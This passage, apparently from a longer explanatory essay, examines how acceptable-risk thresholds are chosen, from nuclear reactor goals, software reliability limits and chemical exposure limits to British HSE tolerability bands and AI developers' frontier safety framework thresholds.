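Analysts repeat this for pipe breaks, fires and other mishaps, often using fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail. They add the results to get the core damage frequency. This procedure is called probabilistic risk assessment, and a 1975 government study first applied it to commercial American reactors.

### The American reactor goals

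The NRC adopted its safety goals for reactors in 1986, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had made the debate over them urgent. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, sets out the two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

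About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives limit the added yearly risk to a thousandth of those rates, or about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. An earlier draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Narrowing the area to ten miles made the objective stricter, because people living farther away no longer lowered the average.

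The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it expected people near a plant to have "no special concern" about it at that level. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. Accident data could not have produced this ratio, and many in the industry argued for 1 percent.

Several groups had already proposed the better-known target, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, which was not calculated from the 0.1 percent rule. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested it as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted. An industry association proposed the same figure in 1981 so that accidents as serious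 as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades. Engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, linked it to the projected lifetime of the whole American nuclear program.

The NRC used the target on trial from 1983 and left it out of the final policy in 1986. In 1990 it brought the number back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It also accepted a second benchmark for new designs: if the core is damaged, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten. Together these allow a large release of radioactivity once in 100,000 reactor-years. To stay within the objective for prompt death, a nearby resident's chance of dying in such a release would have to be no more than

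(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 5 percent

This is plausible if most people evacuate or live upwind. The two benchmarks are much easier to work with than the health objectives, and the advisory committee judged them an adequate substitute. The NRC had also proposed a limit of one large release per million reactor-years. In 1993, its staff found this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives and stopped trying to define "large".

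None of these numbers is a licensing limit. In 1990 the NRC considered the calculations too uncertain for that. It uses the goals mainly to judge its own regulations and to decide whether safety upgrades are worthwhile.

### Predicted core damage and the accident record

A single reactor's history cannot confirm a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 years, so the rate can be checked empirically only by pooling data from many reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, compared with about one expected at that rate. The lower count consists of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with the three Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 treated as one event.

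Other analysts count more accidents. O'Reilly's *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, gives 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* reports that Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the US Senate that the rate might be as high as 1 in 1,400 reactor-years, depending on the definition of core damage.

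The definition matters a great deal. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing at least a given number in 14,400 reactor-years is:

| Accidents counted | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 18 percent | 1 in 2,200 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1.6 percent | 1 in 2 million |
| 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 3 million | Practically zero |

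With three accidents, the record is compatible with the 1-in-10,000 benchmark but not with an average of 1 in 100,000, which is at the low end of what risk assessments typically calculate. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses Bayesian methods and reaches the stronger conclusion that the record rules out the industry's predictions at a very high confidence level, even if safety standards varied over time.

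Raju's conclusion seems right for the most optimistic predictions, but the accident record is weaker evidence about any particular plant because it combines a Soviet design with Western ones, and reactors from before Three Mile Island with reactors that their owners improved afterward. A modern plant could have a rate of 1 in 100,000, but the record can't confirm it.

#### Failures with a common cause

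Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 5 percent of the generator failures in the example above have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or bad fuel. The chance of losing both rises from 0.04 percent to about 0.14 percent, and the calculated frequency of core damage more than triples. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power to several reactors and caused a tsunami that flooded most of their emergency generators.

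Aircraft engineers look for such links by studying what each zone of the aircraft contains, what an outside event such as a bird strike or a burst tire could damage, and which design or maintenance errors could affect several parts at once. This can reveal dependencies that the fault tree missed, but only if someone thinks of them.

#### Scenarios that nobody included

A model leaves out any accident that its builders did not think of or could not quantify. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, objects that analysts often restrict the method to normal operation or to mishaps that begin inside the plant, though it finds nothing wrong with the method in general. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It also acknowledged that how well people run a plant is a major uncertainty that it could not quantify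 in the same way. The FAA likewise does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects, more basically, to picturing accidents as chains of events at all.

Omissions make the calculated risk too low, but cautious assumptions elsewhere can make it too high. The results can also be unstable, as they were for Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and reactor design. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that an accident originally appeared 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after recalculation.

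Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), who addressed questions about the method after Fukushima for the NRC, still call it an important tool for supporting decisions. It can show which weakness in a plant contributes most to the risk, and that ranking may still be correct even if the total is off by a factor of ten. The same error matters more when the total is compared with a fixed limit, because it could turn a pass into a failure.

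### The rule of three

It might seem better to skip the model and test the finished system. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 landings without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Even if no reactor had ever suffered core damage, 14,400 reactor-years of operation would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 4,800 per reactor-year.

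An aircraft system would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. All the world's civil jets together would take 60 years, based on a 2013 estimate that they fly 50 million hours a year.

### Why software is harder

Engineers can partly avoid this problem for hardware by testing components separately and multiplying the results. But software fails when an unusual input triggers a design fault, not because it wears out, and copies of a program share the same fault.

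In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined possible shortcuts for measuring how reliable such software is. Their example was a system allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure.

One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

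Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

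Testing cannot show that a particular set of programs is an exception. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably show no shared failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

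t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even if the developers' methods had succeeded in ten projects out of ten, similar reasoning would give the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success, far from the near-certainty required. Mathematical proofs of a program's correctness help more, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

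### Replies to the argument

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, observed that real aircraft are far safer than tests can show. Realistic testing might demonstrate a rate of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. At that rate, 100 critical systems on each aircraft would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year worldwide. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

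Bishop argued that regulators should count two things that testing ignores. Pilots and backup systems prevent most software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers fix faults once they appear. If N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc the chance that a failure causes an accident, and p_fix the chance that engineers successfully fix the fault after a failure, then the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most:

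N × p_acc / p_fix

With one fault, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident and a 10 percent chance of a fix, the formula gives 0.01. It assumes the fleet is grounded during each attempted fix. If the fleet keeps flying for the three months that a fix takes, the figure rises to 0.021, or about 1.3 accidents per billion hours.

This explains well why flying is safer than the tests can prove, but it is a weaker reason to approve a new aircraft. Nobody knows the number of faults, N, in advance, and with 50 faults the same formula gives half an accident. Bishop also acknowledged that early passengers could face a higher risk than later ones. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, each after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The fleet had kept flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a fix.

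Another response is to start from justified confidence instead of ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative version, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and the analysis uses the least favorable probability distribution that fits it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that strong prior confidence could make the test mileage for a self-driving car feasible.

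At this level of reliability, an assessor's confidence depends almost entirely on what they believed before testing. Suppose that an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults and cautiously assumes that, if it does have them, it fails slightly more often than the target allows. Reaching 95 percent confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes about 750 million failure-free hours instead of three billion. An assessor who started out 95 percent sure would need no testing.

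Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the result depends on whether the simulation is realistic and can detect wrong answers. They also objected to people using their argument to defend certification based on good programming practice alone. They argued that if nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate, society should openly decide whether to accept a higher one, at least at first, or do without the system. Ladkin (2005) had advised giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

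Staged deployment is a practical compromise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars in which developers limit the total risk by restricting early use, then put more cars on the road as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

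## How the acceptable level of risk is chosen

Fault trees and accident records help engineers estimate how often a system will fail, but they don't determine what failure rate is acceptable. Regulators have often set that limit by comparing it with risks people already live with, or by reusing a number chosen for a different purpose.

### One in a million

The best-known figure for an acceptable risk is one in a million, usually meaning the chance that a lifetime's exposure to a chemical will give a person cancer. The figure goes back to a food scare shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, when the US government found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries and advised people not to buy them. The warning nearly ruined the growers, and the health department then asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide what doses of such substances were safe.

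Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety. If none of 100 mice develops a tumor, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5 percent, at 99 percent confidence. A rule that demands absolute safety can therefore make people less safe, because in practice they will accept a tumor-free result in 100 mice as proof. Mantel and Bryan suggested choosing a tiny risk, such as 1 in 100 million, and calling it "virtual safety".

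Confirming such a low risk directly would take about 460 million mice without a tumor, so they extrapolated from smaller experiments. They assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk at least one standard deviation down the bell curve. A risk of 4.5 percent lies 1.695 standard deviations below the mean and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below, so the tested dose has to be divided by:

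10^(5.612 − 1.695) ≈ 8,300

With 1,000 clean mice instead of 100, the divisor falls to about 1,000. Larger experiments therefore allow higher limits, an incentive that Crump found missing from the NOAEL.

The choice of curve can matter more than the choice of risk. Starting from the same 100 mice, a straight line of the kind regulators use for radiation gives much lower doses:

| Permitted risk | Safe dose on the bell curve | Safe dose on a straight line |
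|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 of the tested dose | 1/4,500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1/1,100 | 1/45,000 |

On the bell curve, permitting a hundred times more risk raises the dose only about sevenfold.

Mantel and Bryan called their numbers arbitrary and expected others to vary them. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat," when someone later asked him where 1 in 100 million had come from.

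Kelly, a consulting toxicologist, traced how the FDA then chose its threshold. A 1958 law allowed no residue of cancer-causing animal drugs in food, so the FDA had to decide how small a residue a laboratory test must be able to detect. In 1973 it proposed using Mantel and Bryan's risk level of 1 in 100 million. The final rule of 1977 changed this to 1 in a million, a lifetime risk the FDA described as "essentially zero". The agency had specifically asked for comments on the threshold, but the proposal drew only two comments in all.

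The FDA also stated that the figure was not an acceptable level of residue. But other agencies began to treat it as the most risk they should allow, especially at hazardous waste sites. Kelly compares this to limiting highway traffic to one mile per hour because a car moving that slowly is practically standing still. When she asked the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency, Greenpeace and many others where the number came from, nobody could point to a source, though one person guessed it was the chance of being hit by lightning.

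American regulators have often allowed lifetime cancer risks above one in a million. Rules issued in 1990 for cleaning up waste sites used one in a million as a starting point but generally allowed risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Travis and Hattemer-Frey found in 1988 that 70 percent of regulated carcinogens still posed a lifetime risk above one in a million, and 30 percent posed a risk above 1 in 10,000, according to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*.

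Kelly's history shows that very little argument lay behind the one-in-a-million threshold, though it doesn't show that the threshold is too strict. It is sensible to stop investigating a risk that falls below that level. Using the threshold as a maximum requires a separate argument about what the last reductions needed to reach it cost, and few of the agencies that adopted it seem to have made one.

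### The benzene decision

American workplace limits developed differently because the courts required regulators to justify them. Benzene, an industrial chemical and a component of gasoline, causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so its policy was to set each limit as low as the affected industries could manage. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1 ppm, and the industry sued.

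In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four. At the hearing, Justice John Paul Stevens had told a lawyer, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before OSHA tightens a limit, it must show that workers more likely than not face a significant risk under the existing one.

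Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a point between them. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions where reputable scientists supported them.

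The same risk can seem small or large depending on how it is expressed. An industry witness calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. If the same people worked at that exposure for 45 years, there would be up to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. The Court objected that OSHA had not decided whether this risk was significant, but did not decide the question itself.

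The justices in the majority also disagreed about who should make the choice and how. Justice Powell thought OSHA must also show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits, a requirement the Court rejected the following year in a case about cotton dust. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally avoided the choice by telling the agency to go as far as "feasible" without saying how safe a workplace should be.

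OSHA then adopted a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as its usual benchmark for significance. In 1987 it reissued the 1 ppm benzene limit, this time estimating that a working life at 10 ppm would kill 95 in 1,000 workers through leukemia, and that 1 ppm would still kill 10, which is ten times the benchmark. OSHA may therefore act when a risk reaches the benchmark, but it can reduce the risk only as far as is feasible.

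Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that nothing in the statute required OSHA to quantify the risk, and that a similar demand in climate regulation would force agencies to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be certain. The second point also applies, to some extent, to chemicals with poor data. For benzene, however, the decision made OSHA produce a risk estimate that supported its limit much better than the original policy had.

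The benzene decision also slowed regulation. In 1989 OSHA tightened or introduced limits for hundreds of substances at once, and in 1992 an appeals court struck them all down, largely because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each one. Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, a campaign newsletter, counted only 12 new OSHA limits in about twenty years, though part of that period came before the decision. Most American workplace limits still date from a list that a private association published in 1968.

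### What stood behind the threshold limit values

That association is the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which has no formal ties to the government despite its name. It calls its limits threshold limit values (TLVs). Its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines them as conditions under which ACGIH believes "nearly all workers" can work day after day, over a working lifetime, without adverse health effects. Many other countries based their own limits on ACGIH's list.

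In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) examined the reasons ACGIH published for its limits on nearly 600 substances. For 104 of them, ACGIH's committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had nothing else. Castleman and Ziem found written copies of far less than half of this material. Herbert Stokinger, a former chair of the committee, admitted that some of the information had come by telephone.

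In the 1970s the committee gave Dow and DuPont employees the main responsibility for limits on several of their companies' products. Hervey Elkins, a state health official on the committee, complained in 1975 that volunteers had found the proposed limit for ethylene glycol intolerable within minutes. He added that industry members often recommended values far above those their companies used internally. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that called it particularly important to report data to ACGIH when the company felt a limit was too low. Selective reporting of this kind pushes limits upward even if the data are accurate.

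The committee had few alternatives. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry, and no law made companies share what they knew. Stokinger repeatedly asked companies for data, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic".

Corporate influence alone does not prove that the limits were too high. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested whether they were by re-examining the studies of people that ACGIH had cited. For the 1976 list, those studies had usable data on 158 groups exposed to 70 substances. Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17 percent had adverse effects. For irritants, the figure was 53 percent (93 of 174 people). The limit for butyl alcohol, for example, was 50 ppm, and all ten volunteers who breathed it at that level reported pronounced throat irritation. For the 1986 list, the overall figure was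 14 percent.

Roach and Rappaport also compared the limits with the exposures in the cited studies. In the 1976 data, exposure relative to the limit explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many people were affected. The measured exposures explained 26 percent of the variation in the limits in the 1976 data and 61 percent in the 1986 data. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected what industry seemed able to achieve at the time.

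This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Factories usually control very toxic chemicals more strictly than mild ones, so limits based purely on health would also correlate with actual exposures. For the 1986 list, Roach and Rappaport selected studies that seemed to include exposures at or below the limit, which probably strengthened the correlation.

The counts of affected people are more convincing, although half of the groups had about ten members or fewer. One group of 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl makes up 44 percent of the people used to calculate the 17 percent figure. Fifty of those workers were affected, and without that group the figure would be 27 percent.

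Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years no one whose exposure was kept at or below them had suffered serious health effects. Mastromatteo, then the committee's chair, said that the limits were based on health and on published evidence but might not protect unusually susceptible workers. Roach and Rappaport answered that the limits had fallen over the years from 100 to 10 ppm for benzene and from 500 to 5 ppm for vinyl chloride, which would be surprising if the earlier limits had protected nearly everyone.

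Stokinger's defense may hold for many irritants, whose effects are unpleasant but temporary, though not for benzene. ACGIH had chosen 25 ppm to prevent serious blood changes, but a study it cited found low hemoglobin in 6 of 47 workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm. One person in six or seven is also more than the "small percentage" that ACGIH said might experience discomfort.

ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) now calls for peer-reviewed evidence whenever possible and a balanced, unbiased process. The definition still does not include a number for "nearly all".

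Regulators can reasonably base a limit on what industry can achieve, and OSHA does so openly when it considers feasibility. But when a committee presents such a limit as a health threshold, workers cannot tell how much risk remains. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described a clearer arrangement. One committee judged whether the science supported a safe level. If it found none, a second committee weighed health against cost, and the resulting limit had a different name.

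### The British tolerability framework

HSE also explained its choice of numbers more fully than most regulators. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

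HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. The framework has three regions:

| Annual risk of death | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in unusual cases | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
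| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE based the upper bound for workers on the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE divided this bound by ten for the public. It gave no calculation for doing so, but noted that the result happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower bound of one in a million is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, a risk that does not lead people to change their behavior.

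Michael Barnes, who led a later nuclear inquiry, proposed stricter numbers: 1 in 100,000 for the public and an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE adopted the public figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. It declined to make the worker average a regulatory standard because a company could lower the average by counting more people, such as office staff who receive no radiation.

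Between the bounds, an employer must reduce the risk until further precautions are not reasonably practicable. Suppose 200 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and a machine guard would halve it. The guard would prevent 0.01 deaths a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of the framework, values preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth £10,000 a year. A guard that costs £15,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under HSE's test, the employer would probably still have to install it, because an employer can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

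This test usually determines which risks are acceptable, because the upper bounds "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE still relies on the framework and says its principles have not changed, but stresses that it is not guidance for employers. Many companies use the numbers as targets anyway. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize this practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

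The British one in a million is also much less strict than the American figure, because it applies to each year instead of a whole lifetime. Over 70 years for the public and 40 for workers, the main numbers compare roughly as follows:

| Number | As stated | Over a lifetime or working life |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's "essentially zero" cancer risk | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in a million |
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk to the public | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 14,000 |
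| OSHA's benchmark for significant risk | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE's upper bound for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 140 |
| HSE's upper bound for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 25 |

The last figure equals the cancer risk of a worker who receives ICRP's full radiation limit for 40 years.

### When the grounds for a limit conflict

In 1969 Chauncey Starr proposed judging a technology's risks against risks that people already run, and separating the risks people choose from those imposed on them (Quest Consultants, *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*). HSE's upper bounds, the Concorde target and the American reactor goals are based on comparisons of this kind. The weakness of this method is that existing risks may be high because nobody has tried to reduce them. By 2001 British miners and builders faced far less risk than HSE's upper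 bound for workers allowed, but HSE had not lowered the bound.

Consent is the usual reason for allowing workers more risk than the public. Workers are paid for the risk and can in principle leave, while a plant's neighbors may get little from it. But a miner in a town with one employer has little choice, so consent is a better reason for giving workers a higher limit than for making that limit ten times the public's.

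Fairness and economic efficiency can also conflict. Cost-benefit analysis counts the total harm but doesn't limit the risk to any one person. Regulators can set such a limit, but if they apply it to unrealistic worst cases, they may spend a great deal to protect very few people. Averages can also hide unfairness. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants with a much higher risk.

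People also seem to object more to one accident that kills 50 people than to 50 accidents that kill one person each. HSE therefore treats the risk of an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* says that people fear some causes of death considerably more than others, so the same number of deaths may carry different weight depending on the cause.

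These grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same plant. A hypothetical chemical works has 5,000 neighbors and a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them, which averages 0.0125 deaths a year. The owner could remove the danger for £250,000 a year.

| Ground | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risks | 1 in 400,000 a year for each neighbor, a fortieth of the traffic risk | Tolerable |
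| Cost and benefit | £12,500 of benefit for £250,000 | Not worth fixing |
| Aversion to mass casualties | More frequent than 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

If the 50 victims would always be the people in the houses nearest the fence, each faces a risk of 1 in 4,000, which is above HSE's limit for the public. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the plant now also fails on fairness. To justify the repair on cost alone, HSE would have to value each death prevented at £20 million.

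No formula can settle such a conflict, so it matters who decides. HSE wrote that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgment, with the best technical advice available, and that society should settle disputes over major risks through public debate and elected institutions. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also recommends involving the public alongside cost-benefit analysis. The Canvey Island decision was more publicly accountable than most, since Parliament discussed the risk reports and ministers took responsibility for the outcome.

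Public involvement can also lead to stricter rules than the death rate alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licensing companies that run such activities, even though the historical risk of death was low and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public supported the proposal. HSE explained that people expect an especially high standard of care from those who look after other people's children, a reasonable expectation that death rates don't measure.

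## The thresholds used for AI and the reasons given for them

HSE published its risk limits for public debate, but the companies that build the most capable AI models write most of the AI thresholds themselves, in voluntary documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all draw on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

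### Cyberattacks and manipulation

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach this threshold. The model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

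OpenAI ran internal evaluations over a few days, consulted experts, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is not defined by a test score. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

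Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out is cautious because it requires evidence of safety, as toxicologists are cautious when they start from the lower bound of a benchmark dose. The wording is less satisfactory. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results.

OpenAI has explained more clearly which abilities warrant a threshold than where each threshold should be. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To warrant a threshold, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, The Decoder reported. Neither the definition nor these criteria show why a model that can break into many critical systems would cause damage on that scale while one that can break into a few would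 not. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog AI Lab Watch called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and the next level down, "High", vague. It also worried that models could make human hackers far more effective before they automate any hacking.

OpenAI used the same criteria to drop a threshold. Its first framework, from 2023, had a Critical level for persuasion, defined as content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should still track persuasion, even though much of the response to persuasive AI must come from society.

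Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for nearly the same ability. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company runs "early warning" tests with an alert level set low enough to go off before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches it, staff must show before release that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level.

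When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it said it studies the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then looks for the minimum ability a model needs to play a part in them. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, similar to working backward through a fault tree. But the framework doesn't estimate how much harm a given degree of manipulation would cause, so nobody outside the company can check whether the threshold is in the right place. Two leading developers also disagreed about whether persuasion belongs on the list at all, which shows how much depends on the choice of endpoint.

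### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The AI threshold that comes closest to a measurable quantity belongs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, gives two ways to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as follows:

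- It observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and not just more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

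"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Since progress compounds, the yearly gain is squared, not doubled. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice the rate, a year would bring

9² = 81

times as much. At 1.97 times the rate it would bring 9^1.97, or about 76 times.

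Anthropic chose AI research because faster AI progress could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly, and because research ability is easier to assess in AI than in fields such as energy or weapons. These are good reasons to have a threshold, but Anthropic does not explain why it should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, or why a replacement for its researchers may cost five times as much as they do. It concedes that the threshold, meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

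#### A threshold met by forecast

In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

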